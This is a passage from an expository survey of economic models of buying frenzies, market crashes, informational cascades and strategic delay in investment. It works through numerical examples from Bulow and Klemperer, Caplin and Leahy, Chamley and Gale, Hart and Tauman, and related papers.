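Common values strengthen the effect, because a purchase also raises everybody's estimate of what a unit is worth. In this case, an average of 52 percent of the remaining buyers join after the first sale.

Bulow and Klemperer also consider a seller who supplies more units when the price is higher. A buyer with a high valuation is then even surer of getting a unit, and the market-clearing price is easier to predict, so the willingness-to-pay curve is flatter still. They conjecture that frenzies are therefore larger, and in their uniform example this holds for any linear supply curve that gives the same expected sales. Crashes are probably smaller, because the seller's adjustments absorb part of any surprise about demand. In the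 extreme case, where the seller would supply any quantity at a single price, everybody who wants a unit at that price buys at the same moment and no crash follows.

The same mathematics describes firms that invest before a new market opens, such as the market for a drug whose patent is about to expire. If there is room for *K* firms, investing early is like paying a higher price for one of *K* places, because the firm ties up its money for longer. One firm's investment can then set off a rush by others with quite different prospects. After that, there may be a period when everybody knows that nobody will invest.

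### Can the seller avoid a frenzy?

When the price falls continuously, only one buyer makes the first purchase. Real sellers usually change their prices in steps, so even the first offer may attract many buyers at once. In the earlier example of a price cut from 50 to 49.99, the probability of at least one sale is over 97 percent. If only one buyer takes the offer, the price has to crash to 44.09, because most people expected more demand.

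Bulow and Klemperer mention a possible real case, the 1979 sale of $1 billion of IBM securities led by Salomon Brothers, which was then the largest corporate bond issue in history. After several days about $300 million remained unsold, and the price fell by roughly $45 per $1,000 bond, a large drop for debt with almost no risk of default. The episode fits the pattern of a fixed price followed by a sudden cut, but on its own it can't show that the buyers reasoned as the model assumes.

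Among procedures in which the seller calls out prices and the units go to the buyers with the highest valuations, only one almost surely avoids a frenzy. The seller starts high and lowers the price continuously until one unit sells. After every sale, he must refuse to sell any more at that price, immediately raise it to at least what a top buyer is now willing to pay, and let it fall again.

Bulow and Klemperer think frenzies and crashes are nearly inevitable in their model, but they are cautious about applying it to the stock market. The model has only one seller, his whole supply is available at any price he quotes, and only the buyers have private information. They also note that irrational traders, or traders who can't all act at a given moment, may make frenzies and crashes smaller and rarer, because the crowd's response to a price would then contain less information to react to.

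### When the seller raises the price after each sale

A seller may well end up following the rule that avoids frenzies, even though it sounds contrived. In *Managing Strategic Buyers*, Hörner and Samuelson (2011) studied a seller who has to sell her stock before a deadline and can't commit to future prices. She can change the price as often as she likes, and she always sets the price that is best for her from then on. The buyers are all present from the start, and their private valuations are uniformly distributed.

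With *k* units and at least *k* + 5 buyers, the price falls continuously until the first sale. If there are *n* buyers, one with valuation *v* buys at

*v* × (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*,

which is the same as in Bulow and Klemperer's model. The price then jumps to *v* × (*n* − *k*) ÷ (*n* − 1). For 20 buyers and 10 units, this is a rise from 0.5*v* to 0.526*v*, exactly enough to keep everybody else from joining. Hörner and Samuelson find that the seller's expected revenue is also the same as in the model with frenzies. Many different price paths maximise revenue, and a seller who reprices freely picks one on which buyers come forward one at a time.

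The most important limit on the frenzy result is that buyers will buy together only if the price stays fixed for a moment. Willingness to pay is equally flat in both models, so a small event brings many buyers to the point of buying in either one. An underwriter who supports the price of a new issue holds it fixed, as does a shop with printed price tags, but software that reprices after every sale may not.

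When there are few buyers, the seller's inability to commit causes a different kind of bunching. With one unit and at most five buyers, she keeps the price too high for anyone to accept until just before the deadline. The price then collapses in a series of jumps but stays above her costs. Any offers therefore come at the very end, and several buyers may make offers at the same jump.

Smith asked whether traders would still cluster in a financial market. In his model, a market maker sets prices so that he expects to break even on each trade. Some traders have private signals about an asset's value and choose when to trade, while others trade at random times for reasons of their own. The market closes at a random moment. The market maker raises his price after each purchase, because the buyer may have had a favorable signal. Traders with the strongest signals trade first, since they are the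 most confident that someone else will soon buy and drive the price up.

Smith conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a purchase still speeds up the ones that follow. Traders who were about to buy would do so sooner, and those who were about to sell would wait longer, at least for a while. If he is right, purchases in such a market come closer together in time, but at rising prices and not all at once.

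### Buyers who arrive over time

Airlines, hotels and clothes shops can't assume that all their customers will be there on the first day. In *Revenue Management with Forward-Looking Buyers*, Board and Skrzypacz (2016) model buyers who arrive at random times and decide whether to wait. The buyers would rather have the item sooner, and the seller commits to a pricing plan in advance.

The seller's best plan is to sell, at each moment, to anyone whose valuation is above a cutoff. The cutoff depends only on how many units are left and how much time remains, so he doesn't need to know how many people are waiting. In an earlier draft, Board and Skrzypacz explain that delaying the sale to the leading buyer doesn't affect when the buyers behind her get their units. Those later buyers' valuations therefore change the profit from selling now and the profit from waiting by the same amount.

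The seller can carry out this plan with posted prices, plus an auction if one unit is left at the deadline. When the flow of new customers is steady or shrinking, the price drifts down between sales and jumps up after each one. A sale has the opposite effect to the one in Bulow and Klemperer's model. With fewer units left, the seller can be more selective, so the cutoff rises. The waiting customers all had valuations below the old cutoff, so none of them buys until the cutoff has come back down. Purchases still cluster, but around the deadline. Prices fall quickly as the deadline approaches if two or more units are left, and many more of the sales take place near the end than if customers never considered waiting.

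Correa, Cristi and Vargas Koch (2024) study the same problem in the limiting case of a continuum of buyers, each negligibly small. *Dynamic Pricing of an Expiring Item under Strategic Buyers with Stochastic Arrival* (2025) considers a single item whose price can change continuously while buyers arrive at random. Neither setting leaves much room for a frenzy in Bulow and Klemperer's sense. In the first, one buyer's purchase hardly changes what the others can expect, and in the second, nothing is left to sell after the first purchase.

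A seller who can't commit to her future actions may cause a burst of sales on purpose. One reason is that a large stock can reduce what she expects to earn. In Hörner and Samuelson's model, if the highest possible valuation is 1, a seller with 20 buyers expects to earn about 4.76 from 10 units but only 3.57 from 15. A seller with 15 units would therefore gain by destroying five before she started selling. She can't just hold them back, because the buyers know she would be tempted to sell them later.

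Dilmé and Li (2019), in *Revenue Management without Commitment*, show how a seller can use flash sales to raise the price later customers will pay. Customers who value the item highly arrive at random and buy at the regular price, which drifts down over time and jumps up after each sale. If too much stock is left as the deadline approaches, the seller makes the remaining units scarcer by offering some at a low price that also attracts bargain hunters. If a customer who waits is very likely to get a unit in a flash sale, the seller starts by selling off all but one unit. Several units then sell at one low price, as in a frenzy, but the trigger is excess stock rather than another customer's purchase. The early flash sales are wasteful because some units go to bargain hunters when customers who value them more might still arrive.

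DeGraba (1995), in *Buying Frenzies and Seller-Induced Excess Demand*, uses "buying frenzy" in a different sense, for a rush that a monopolist creates by deliberately offering too few units. Customers don't yet know how much they will like the product, so their estimates of its value are closer together than their eventual valuations will be, and the monopolist wants to sell to them at this stage. They would rather wait until they know more, but the product would be sold out by then. Courty and Nasiry (2016), in *Product Launches and Buying Frenzies*, extend the idea to a firm that makes and sells a new product over time, such as a mobile phone, video game or luxury car. They find that these frenzies occur when customers are sufficiently unsure of their own valuations. In Bulow and Klemperer's model, buyers know their own valuations exactly and are unsure only about one another's.

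## How investors' private bad news stays hidden and then comes out at once

In Caplin and Leahy's model of half-built plants, an industry can keep building after most of its firms have received bad news, largely because a firm that stops too soon must pay to start again.

### The decision to keep building

The main application in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* is industry investment, and *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning* sets out that model in detail. A plant takes several periods to build. A firm pays an entry cost to begin and then one unit of money for each period it builds. When the plant is finished, the firm sells one unit of output if demand is high and nothing if demand is low. High and low demand are equally likely at the start. There are very many firms, each too small to affect the market price.

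In every period of building, a firm receives a good or bad private signal about demand, which is right with probability *p*. It also sees what all the other firms have done so far. It can then continue, suspend its project, restart a suspended one or cancel. Suspending is free, but restarting costs at least as much as one period of building and at most as much as entering.

This restart cost is what makes a firm with bad news hesitate. Suppose it expects the most pessimistic firms to suspend in this period, and their number to reveal the state of demand. If it suspends too and demand is low, it saves one unit, because it would have quit a period later anyway. If demand is high, it has to pay the restart cost, *R*. After *t* bad signals and no good ones, the odds on low demand are [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]ᵗ to 1, so suspending is worthwhile only if

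[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]ᵗ ≥ *R*.

This gives the earliest possible date for the first suspensions. With *R* measured in periods of building costs, the number of bad signals in a row that a firm needs is:

| | *R* = 2 | *R* = 5 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals right 60% of the time | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Signals right 70% of the time | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Signals right 90% of the time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first suspensions can't come too late either, because a firm that has heard only bad news won't keep paying indefinitely. A higher entry cost delays these suspensions. Fewer firms enter, so the price will be higher if demand turns out to be strong, and a firm needs more bad news before it gives up that prospect.

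### An illustration in three stages

In this invented example, everybody starts out 80 percent sure that demand will be high. At the end of every month, each firm gets a report that is right 70 percent of the time. A firm suspends if it puts the chance of high demand below 50 percent.

Caplin and Leahy call the first stage routine behaviour. After one month, a firm with a bad report has lowered its probability of high demand from 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) to 63 percent (12 to 7), while a firm with a good report has raised it to 90 percent. Both keep building, so the industry is in an informational cascade for that month. If demand is low, 70 percent of the firms now have bad news, but an observer learns nothing from seeing every site at work, because firms would keep building whatever their reports were.

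Some firms reach the threshold in the second month. A second bad report lowers a firm's estimate to 42 percent, so it suspends. A firm with one good and one bad report is back at 80 percent and continues. The chance of two bad reports is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent if demand is high and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent if it is low.

In the third stage, the other firms respond. With thousands of firms, the share that suspends will be very close to either 49 percent or 9 percent, so every firm can tell whether demand is low or high. If about 49 percent have suspended, the rest quit too, including firms with two good reports that were 96 percent sure of high demand the day before. If only about 9 percent have suspended, the others carry on and the suspended firms restart. Most of these episodes are false alarms, because demand is high four times in five.

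After a collapse, 91 percent of the firms can truthfully say they had already received at least one bad report. This is the "wisdom after the fact" in the paper's title.

In a small industry, the number of firms that suspend can be misleading. With the same reports but only 20 firms, an outsider who sees five suspend should put the chance of high demand at 83 percent, slightly higher than at the start. If a sixth suspends, the chance falls to 34 percent. One firm's bad luck with its reports could therefore determine whether a temporary pause looks like the start of a slump.

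### What the delay costs

With very many firms, anyone who could see all of the first month's reports would have known the state of demand a month before any firm suspended, because 70 percent of the reports would be bad if demand was low and 30 percent if it was high. Twenty firms would usually have been enough. If demand was low, about 14 of their reports would be bad and six good, which would reduce the chance of high demand to less than half a percent.

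Because the firms keep their reports to themselves, all of them pay for a second month of building when demand is low, and 51 percent pay for a third. The waste comes to 1.51 months' spending per firm. When demand is high, 9 percent of the firms have to pay the restart cost. If that is 1.2 months' spending, the waste in this case is only 0.11 months per firm, and the average over both cases is 0.39. (The 50 percent rule is a simplification, but at this restart cost, firms that worked out their costs exactly would make the same choices.)

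A firm with one bad report could help the others by stopping early, but it would bear the risk of a needless restart alone. If a random 1 percent of the firms in a large enough industry promised to suspend after a single bad report, their behaviour would reveal the state of demand a month earlier, and the average waste would fall to about 0.20 months' spending per firm. But each of these firms would do better to break its promise, build for another month and watch the rest of the 1 percent.

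The same conflict makes people wait in other stopping games, and *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning* cites a 1996 review by Gale which found that wasteful delay occurs under a broad range of assumptions. In Caplin and Leahy's basic model, however, the firms waste only time and money. They all eventually make the right choice, unlike the diners in Banerjee's queue, who can stay at the worse restaurant for ever.

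### What the sudden exit depends on

If restarting were cheap enough, bad news would come out almost as soon as it arrived. In the illustration, if a restart cost only half a month's spending, a firm would suspend whenever it put the chance of high demand below two thirds. One bad report would be enough to make it suspend, and the firms would know the truth a month sooner.

The model also depends on coarse actions, as the queue models do. Each firm must either build at full speed or stop. If firms could instead set their pace in proportion to their confidence, then after the first reports the industry would be working at 82 percent of full speed when demand was high and 71 percent when it was low. Total spending would therefore reveal whether demand was high or low even if no firm suspended work.

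A simulation in Chamley's notes shows how much a yes-or-no choice can conceal. Five hundred people decide in turn whether to invest in a project that is in fact good. Each has one weak private signal and sees the earlier decisions. In 97 of 100 runs nobody invested, and the publicly estimated chance that the project was good stayed at about 27 percent. If people had seen one another's signals instead, that estimate would have risen above 99 percent at least 95 times in 100.

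Each person in Chamley's queue gets a single signal, but Caplin and Leahy's firms keep receiving new ones, which is why their routine eventually breaks down. If the reports in the illustration had stopped after the first month, every firm would have kept building until its plant was finished. Chamley and Zhou (2022), in *Delay and Learning in Coordination*, describe the early stage of the model as herding by firms with bad news. The herding ends when enough firms have received a string of bad signals that outweighs the public's optimism.

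In earlier models of irreversible investment, all firms had the same information and learned from the results of past projects, and investment tended to change gradually. In Caplin and Leahy's model, firms privately learn different things at the same time, so a lot of evidence can build up before any of it becomes public.

The bad news can also come out in stages. Caplin and Leahy consider a version in which the first suspensions don't settle the question. Some firms then follow, while others continue and gather more private signals until the next round. This produces several clusters of suspensions with quiet periods in between, which is probably closer to how real industries behave.

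The assumption of many small firms is harder to relax. If there are only a few, each may keep building despite bad signals in the hope of gaining a larger share of the market. Caplin and Leahy argue that this delays the first suspensions further. Those suspensions could even encourage other firms to continue instead of suspending too, since a rival's exit leaves more room for those that stay. A test on semiconductor plants found this effect among plants using conventional technology.

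### Debt crises, bank runs and political upheavals

Caplin and Leahy develop a full model only for industry investment. They sketch how the same three stages might also occur in the international debt crisis, bank runs and political upheavals.

The debt crisis is the closest parallel to the half-built plants. A bank that has lent to a foreign government may doubt that it will be repaid, but other banks can't see those doubts as long as it keeps renewing its loans. In August 1982, Mexico announced that it was suspending payments, which abruptly ended a long lending boom. According to an IMF history, Mexico was neither the first indebted economy to get into trouble nor the one with the worst problems, but its crisis alerted the world to a possible systemic collapse. Such a strong reaction to a case no worse than earlier ones fits the idea that many lenders were already worried. But the banks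 had also counted on governments and the IMF to support the borrowers. Doubts about that support could have made them all withdraw together, even if they had learned nothing from one another.

Bank runs and uprisings fit the investment model less well, because each participant's payoff depends directly on how many others act. A protester is safer in a large crowd. A sudden rush could therefore occur without any hidden bad news.

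In Chamley and Zhou's model, an attack on a bank or a currency succeeds only if enough people join. People who wait can see whether the number of early attackers has passed a certain level. When people lose little by waiting, many hold back to watch, so fewer attack early and the attack is less likely to succeed. In one example, people notice a run once a tenth of the depositors have joined it. The bank would need reserves of 90 percent of its deposits if everyone had to decide at once, but it needs no more than 10 percent if they can wait. The chance to learn from others makes a collapse less likely here, whereas in Caplin and Leahy's model it ends in mass exit.

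### A crash after four ordinary days

Caplin and Leahy's firms receive new private reports. Hart and Tauman (2004), in *Market Crashes Without External Shocks*, showed that a market can turn suddenly even if nobody learns anything new except by watching the trading. Their motivating case is October 1987, when Wall Street lost over 20 percent of its value in one day without significant bad news in the days before.

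In Hart and Tauman's example, there are nine possible states of the world, all equally likely. States 1, 5 and 9 are bad. Two traders, Alice and Bob, have different partial information:

- Alice knows only whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9.
- Bob knows only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is exactly 9.

Alice and Bob each sell if the chance of a bad state is at least 0.3 and buy otherwise. Suppose the true state is 1. Alice sees one bad state among three possible states, so she sells. Bob sees one among four, so he buys.

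They do the same on each of the first four days, but every trade adds to what is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

| Day | States still possible by common knowledge | What the day's trading rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–9 | 9, because Bob would have sold |
| 2 | 1–8 | 7 and 8, because Alice would have bought |
| 3 | 1–6 | 5 and 6, because Bob would have sold |
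| 4 | 1–4 | 4, because Alice would have bought |
| 5 | 1–3 | Nothing: both now want to sell |

On day 2, for instance, everybody knows that state 9 has been ruled out. If the state were 7 or 8, Alice would know it was not a bad one and would buy. She sells, so everyone can rule out both. Neither trader ever thought 7 or 8 was possible, but Bob could not be sure at first what Alice believed about his own beliefs. He changes his mind only when Alice sells on day 4 and he can rule out state 4. Like Alice, he now has three possible states left, one of them bad, so he stops buying.

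The quiet period can be arbitrarily long. With (*n* + 1)² states in a similar arrangement, the crash comes on day 2*n* + 1, so with 100 states, it follows 18 ordinary days. The effect also persists if the probabilities change slightly, even if Alice and Bob start with different ones.

The calm before the crash therefore differs from the routine in Caplin and Leahy's model, where firms reveal nothing while they all keep building. Alice and Bob reveal something on most days, although neither changes what they do until the end. Their crash would happen in exactly the same way in states 2 and 3, which are good, and they couldn't tell these states from state 1 even by pooling their information, so the crash isn't a delayed discovery of the truth.

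The example is much simpler than a real market, because its traders follow fixed rules and the price doesn't have to move before the crash. Hart and Tauman say the result would still hold with changing prices and quantities if traders' rules revealed the same information, which is a strong condition. They also point out that two traders alone would not behave this way. On day 4, Bob would realise that his buy order could go through only if Alice was selling, in which case he should sell too. Other traders therefore have to be present, so that Bob can buy from somebody else while he watches Alice.

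### Why crashes may be faster than booms

Markets often fall faster than they rise, and none of this explains why. After the peso crisis of 1994, Mexican lending rates rose from 21 to 91 percent in four months and took 33 months to come back down. *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash* (Veldkamp, 2004) attributes the difference to how much there is to observe in good times and bad.

In her model, entrepreneurs choose between borrowing to start a venture and working for a fixed wage. All ventures have the same chance of success, which is higher when the economy is in a good state. The state occasionally switches, and nobody can observe it directly, but everybody sees which ventures succeed. When people are optimistic, loans are cheap and many entrepreneurs borrow, so there are many more results to learn from than in a slump.

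Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 percent of ventures succeed in the good state and 30 percent in the bad one. In a boom, people are 90 percent sure that the state is good, and they observe 20 ventures a month. If the state has just turned bad, a typical month brings six successes and 14 failures, and their confidence that the state is good falls to 1 percent. In a slump, they put the chance of a good state at 10 percent and observe only two ventures a month. Even if both succeed, their estimate rises only to 38 percent.

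Veldkamp compares this economy with one in which people always observe the same number of results. In that economy, if good and bad results are equally informative, a rise in the lending rate is as likely as a fall of the same size. When the number of results they observe depends on the level of activity, the largest possible rise is bigger than the largest possible fall. Simulated lending rates from her model are about as lopsided as those in emerging-market bond data.

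Veldkamp's explanation seems to contradict Caplin and Leahy's, in which people learn nothing from an industry working at full capacity, but the two differ in what people can observe. Veldkamp's investors see whether ventures have succeeded, whereas a half-built plant has no results yet, so the public sees only its owner's decision to continue. Chamley defends models in which people learn only from decisions by arguing that an investment may take a year or two to pay off. Hidden bad news should therefore matter most for long projects, and Veldkamp's mechanism for projects with quick, visible results.

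Her data give some reason to prefer her explanation for lending markets. If the pattern came from firms' reluctance to make irreversible investments, as in Chamley and Gale's theory, the asymmetry should be strongest for the largest corporate loans, but it is weakest for them. This evidence is indirect because it uses loan size as a proxy for how irreversible the underlying investment is.

Veldkamp's investors share the same beliefs, so they have no private news to hide and don't overreact. She suggests that adding a model of overreaction, such as herding, would produce crashes that are faster than booms even when little has changed in the economy. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) shows how rational herding can produce a slow boom and a sudden crash. Investors in the model judge a new technology by their own information and by how much others invest.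 The cycle occurs when the technology is unproductive but investors' first information about it happens to be too favourable.

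## How waiting for others to invest ends in a surge or a collapse

Chamley and Gale study firms that have yet to invest, whereas Caplin and Leahy's firms have already started building and must decide when to give up. In Chamley and Gale's motivating story, an economy has been in a slump, and some firms now find risky but promising projects. Finding such a project is a sign that conditions are improving, but a firm would be more certain if it saw others invest. If they all wait for that, nobody learns anything and the slump goes on.

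In the model, a random number *n* of the *N* players hold an option to invest. Other players can't see an option until its holder uses it, and players without one can do nothing. Investing yields *v*(*n*), which rises with the number of options and is negative when there are too few. Each period of waiting multiplies the payoff by a discount factor *δ*, which is less than 1. The number of options affects every investor's return, regardless of how many are used.

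*V* is the expected value of investing now, given that one holds an option. Chamley and Gale assume *V* is positive at the start, so a holder who had to decide immediately would invest.

### The value of waiting one period

Suppose that every other holder invests this period with probability *λ*. A holder who waits will see how many of them do so. If *k* others invest, she can recalculate the value of investing, *V*(*k*), and go ahead only if it is positive. Before discounting, waiting is therefore worth

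*W*(*λ*) = the sum over all *k* of *p*(*k*) × max[*V*(*k*), 0],

where *p*(*k*) is the probability that *k* others invest.

A higher *λ* makes waiting more informative. If, for example, each holder tosses a coin to decide whether to invest, and those who get heads must get heads again on a second toss, investing becomes less likely. An observer who sees only how many holders invest then knows less than one who saw the first tosses.

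Chamley and Gale prove that a player can calculate the value of waiting by looking only one period ahead, as if she had to decide next period once and for all, even though she might wait for many periods. If investing is still profitable next period, some holders must be willing to do it, and since all holders are in the same position, investing is at least as good for her as waiting longer. If it is unprofitable, nobody will invest and no more news will come.

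In the symmetric equilibrium, what happens in any period depends on the current value of *V*:

- If *V* ≤ 0, nobody invests, now or later.
- If *V* ≥ *δW*(1), everybody with an option invests at once. Even learning how many options there are wouldn't be worth a period's delay.
- Otherwise, holders randomise. They invest with the one probability *λ* that makes them indifferent between investing and waiting:

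*V* = *δW*(*λ*).

There is exactly one such probability, because the value of waiting rises with *λ*, from below *V* when nobody else invests to above *V* when everyone else does.

### Two firms that both have good news

In an example with two firms, a firm with an option thinks the other also has one with probability 0.6. Investing yields +1 if both have an option and −1 if only one does, and *δ* = 0.9.

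Investing now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the firm waits, it sees the other invest with probability 0.6*λ*, and can then safely invest and gain 1. If it stays out whenever it sees no investment, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6*λ* = 0.54*λ*. The two values are equal when *λ* = 0.37.

A firm that sees no investment by the other is right to stay out. The chance that the other firm has an option but didn't use it is 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.38, and the chance that it never had one is 0.40. The second is slightly larger, so investing would lose money on average, and neither firm will ever invest.

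If both firms have options, each waits in the first period with probability 0.63, so the chance that both wait is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 percent. Both then give up for good, even though each would have gained 1 by investing, because each takes the other's waiting as a sign that the other has no option.

The firms gain nothing from being able to watch each other. Each has an expected gain of 0.2, the same as if it could not see the other, whereas it would expect 0.6 if it knew from the start whether both had options. Chamley and Gale show that, in general, players gain nothing overall from watching each other. In the first period, every holder either invests or is indifferent between investing and waiting, so her expected payoff is *V*. The losses from delay cancel everything that players gain by learning from one another.

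### Why quick reactions make a collapse more likely

Chamley and Gale find that the outcome is sensitive to how fast players can react. In the two-firm example, *λ* = 1 ÷ 3*δ* as long as the firms randomise. If a year's delay always costs a tenth of the payoff, the time that a firm needs to respond to the other's move has the following effect:

| Time needed to react | Chance that a firm with an option invests at once | Chance that neither ever invests, if both have options |
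|---|---|---|
| One week | 33% | 44% |
| One year | 37% | 40% |
| Five years | 56% | 19% |
| Ten years | 96% | 0.2% |

If firms took more than about ten and a half years to react, both would invest immediately. When reacting takes only a week, a firm loses almost nothing by waiting, so it will invest now only if it would learn almost nothing useful by waiting another week. The probability *λ* therefore falls to about a third. At that level, a week without an investment leaves a firm just short of breaking even, which is enough to stop it from investing.

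Quick reactions also end the game early. If the holders randomise and nobody invests, the value of investing becomes negative and the game ends. The game therefore continues only if at least one player invests in each period, so all investment ends within *N* periods. If twenty firms can respond to one another within a day, all their investment will end within twenty days, even if the projects would have remained available for years.

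### What changes in a large group

Now suppose there are 1,000 firms. In good times 600 of them have options, in bad times 400 do, and good and bad times are equally likely. A firm with an option again puts the chance of good times at 0.6, and if it invests, it gains 1 in good times and loses 1 in bad times. With *δ* = 0.9, each firm with an option has only about a 0.3 percent chance of investing in the first period. In good times, just under two of the 600 invest in that period on average. There is a 16 percent chance that none do, and then all 600 miss the opportunity.

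With 10,000 firms, each holder would be about ten times less likely to invest, and the number that invested would hardly change. Chamley and Gale conclude that in a large group, extra players only add to the number who delay.

If some firms do invest, the others become more optimistic and randomise again. When a holder is 91 percent sure of good times, she prefers to invest at once, because even learning the truth would not be worth losing a tenth of the payoff. (At probability *q*, investing is worth 2*q* − 1 and waiting for the truth is worth 0.9*q*.) In this example, seven investments in the first period are enough to make everyone else invest. In a large group, therefore, hardly anyone invests for a period, and then investment either surges or collapses.

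Surges are seldom mistaken if players are patient. With *δ* = 0.99, holders would have to be 99 percent sure before they all went ahead. Collapses remain common, however. Their frequency follows from the result that waiting leaves each holder with an expected gain of only *V*, which is 0.2 here. If the firms are almost perfectly patient, a holder gains 1 when there is a surge, which happens only in good times, and nothing otherwise. A surge must therefore have a probability of 0.2. Since good times have a probability of 0.6, the firms take the opportunity in only a third of them.

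Two equally patient firms miss the opportunity less often, only 44 percent of the time when both have options. But when only one firm has an option, it invests by mistake a third of the time. In these examples, a larger group makes fewer bad investments but misses more good ones.

### Taking turns and talking

The collapse depends partly on the assumption that everybody with an option behaves the same way. Suppose the two firms understand that firm A decides first. If A has an option, it invests and expects 0.2, because B won't invest first and A would learn nothing by waiting. B waits, invests only if A did, and expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Neither firm wants to change its behaviour, and they never miss an opportunity that is good for both.

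*Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) extends this idea to larger groups, in which a few players (a "bunch") decide in each period while the rest watch. The bunch must be small enough that its members would not rather wait and watch too, and large enough that the others learn enough to make waiting worthwhile. If most of the bunch invest, everyone else invests in the next period. If very few do, nobody else ever invests. If the number is in between, another bunch decides.

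Outsiders have to know how large the bunch is. Five investments among 1,000 players are disappointing if all 1,000 were free to invest, but excellent news if only five were supposed to decide.

All of Wang's asymmetric equilibria are more efficient than the one in which everybody randomises. But the players have to agree on who goes first, and A would rather be in B's position. Wang suggests that small differences between players, such as how patient they are, could settle the order, because one order is then best for the group.

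One person's choice in the first group can determine whether everyone who follows acts. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) analyzes a case in which several "bellwethers" choose before everyone else. The followers use their own information only if a specific number of bellwethers act. If one more acts, all the followers act too, and if one fewer does, none of them act.

Firms could also try telling each other whether they have good news. Gossner and Melissas (2004), in *Informational Cascades Elicit Private Information*, find that the chance to learn from others makes such messages less credible, because a firm that hopes to learn from others' investments has a reason to sound optimistic whatever it knows. This reason disappears if the message sets off a cascade, since the firm then learns nothing about the others' information from how they react. Honest communication is therefore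 possible in their model, but only for projects with a high expected surplus.

In all these models, an investment affects other people only through what they learn from it. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) adds a direct effect by making a risky action more attractive when more people take it. People with private signals can take the action early or wait to see what share of the others took it. Someone who moves early gives the others two reasons to join, because her move is evidence in favor of the action and also adds to the number of people taking it.

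### Does the best-informed player go first?

In Chamley and Gale's model, all option holders have equally good information. Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, lets the quality of information differ between players, each of whom knows only the quality of her own. Players with better information wait for less time, as Nica (2011) explains in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*, so nobody has to randomise. Even the best-informed player waits a while, because she can't be sure that nobody else knows more.

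When the leader finally moves, the others can tell that her information is the best. Suppose they are choosing between two projects, A and B, which at first seem equally promising. The leader's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and she chooses A. A second player has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time and favours B. The leader's choice gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, and the second player's own signal gives odds of 7 to 3 against it. Combining them gives a 63 percent chance that A is better, so the second player follows the leader. A third player with the same signal as the second also follows. If both followers had pooled their evidence with the leader's, they would have put the chance that A is better at only 42 percent.

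Zhang concluded that a cascade always follows the first move. Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, showed that this holds only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. In the example, if the right project pays 1 and investing costs 0.7, a follower whose signal favours B invests in neither project, while one whose signal favours A is 90 percent sure that A is right and invests. Their choices reveal their signals, so there is no cascade. Cartwright's corrected equilibrium still has the initial delay.

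The order in which people invest can be different if the first investment shows everybody how good the project is. In 1929 the German physician Werner Forssmann pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his own heart, which most people believed would be fatal. Other doctors could then learn from the result as well as from his willingness to try. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) uses this case to introduce a model in which the first investor takes the gain or loss and everybody else then knows how good the project is.

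Moving second is more attractive here than in Chamley and Gale's model, because the second player avoids every bad project. If the players' information makes a cascade possible, somebody may invest immediately. Otherwise, all the players wait for a time, and they become more pessimistic the longer nobody invests. When their information is of similar quality, they become less and less likely ever to invest, and too few good projects go ahead.

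When some players have much better information than others, the badly informed may invest first. A well-informed player with a very good signal is so optimistic that she will wait only if somebody else is likely to invest soon. In equilibrium, the badly informed player therefore has to invest at a higher rate. This also makes his inaction more revealing, so the well-informed player learns more from him than he learns from her. If nobody else has invested, he eventually does, while she may wait indefinitely even though she still expects a profit. Investment can then be excessive, and the badly informed bear most of the loss.

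### When firms have different costs

In *Investment dynamics with common and private values* (Levin and Peck, 2008), each firm has its own cost of investing and a signal about the common return. *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2012) calculates the equilibrium for several small versions of this game, which were used in an experiment. The return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and *δ* = 0.9.

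If investing costs everyone 6.5, a player with a good signal expects a profit of 0.5. With two players, she invests immediately with probability 0.49. With ten, that probability falls to 0.07 because she would learn much more by waiting.

If each player's cost is instead equally likely to be 3.5 or 6.5, a high-cost player never invests in the first round, however good her signal. Players with low costs and good signals expect a profit of 3.5 and invest first, so she can wait for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues would say that high-cost players are in a cascade of waiting, because they wait in that round regardless of their signals.

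Levin and Peck also find that a large number of investments can be bad news, which they call a reversal. This may happen because a firm with very low costs can afford to invest despite a bad signal. Suppose the low-cost firms with good signals invest first, and enough of them do so that the low-cost firms with bad signals follow, while a high-cost firm waits. If four firms invest in the first round and one in the second, the waiting firm can infer four good signals and one bad one. If four invest in the second round instead of one, the good and bad signals cancel out, and the waiting firm has less reason to invest although more firms have done so.

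### Recessions and booms

In Chamley and Gale's model, a collapse is permanent. In *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades* (Peck and Yang, 2009), the return on investment switches between high and low from time to time. A new generation of firms arrives in each period, sees what earlier firms did and receives private signals. Each firm can invest in the first round of the period, or wait and decide in the second.

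Cascades now end by themselves because the evidence behind them goes out of date. In Peck and Yang's simulation, there are 100 firms, signals are right 65 percent of the time, the cost is half the high return, and the state stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.95. Once everybody knows that returns are low, nobody invests until eleven periods have passed, because before then even a firm with a good signal can't expect a profit.

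The option to wait prolongs the recession after this point. The expected profit is still tiny, so even a little information is worth waiting for, and firms with good signals nearly always hold back. But as soon as one firm invests, the others with good signals follow in the second round, and firms can tell from how many invest whether returns have improved. Peck and Yang suggest that speeches meant to encourage business confidence might therefore work, since firms with good signals are indifferent between investing and waiting, and a little encouragement could lead one of them to invest.

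Being able to wait shortens booms. If firms can't wait, all of them invest for eleven periods after they learn that returns are high, whatever their signals, so a downturn during that time goes unnoticed. If they can wait and *δ* = 0.9, this phase lasts only about one period. Firms with bad signals then start to hold back in the first round, and firms can tell from how many do so whether returns have fallen.

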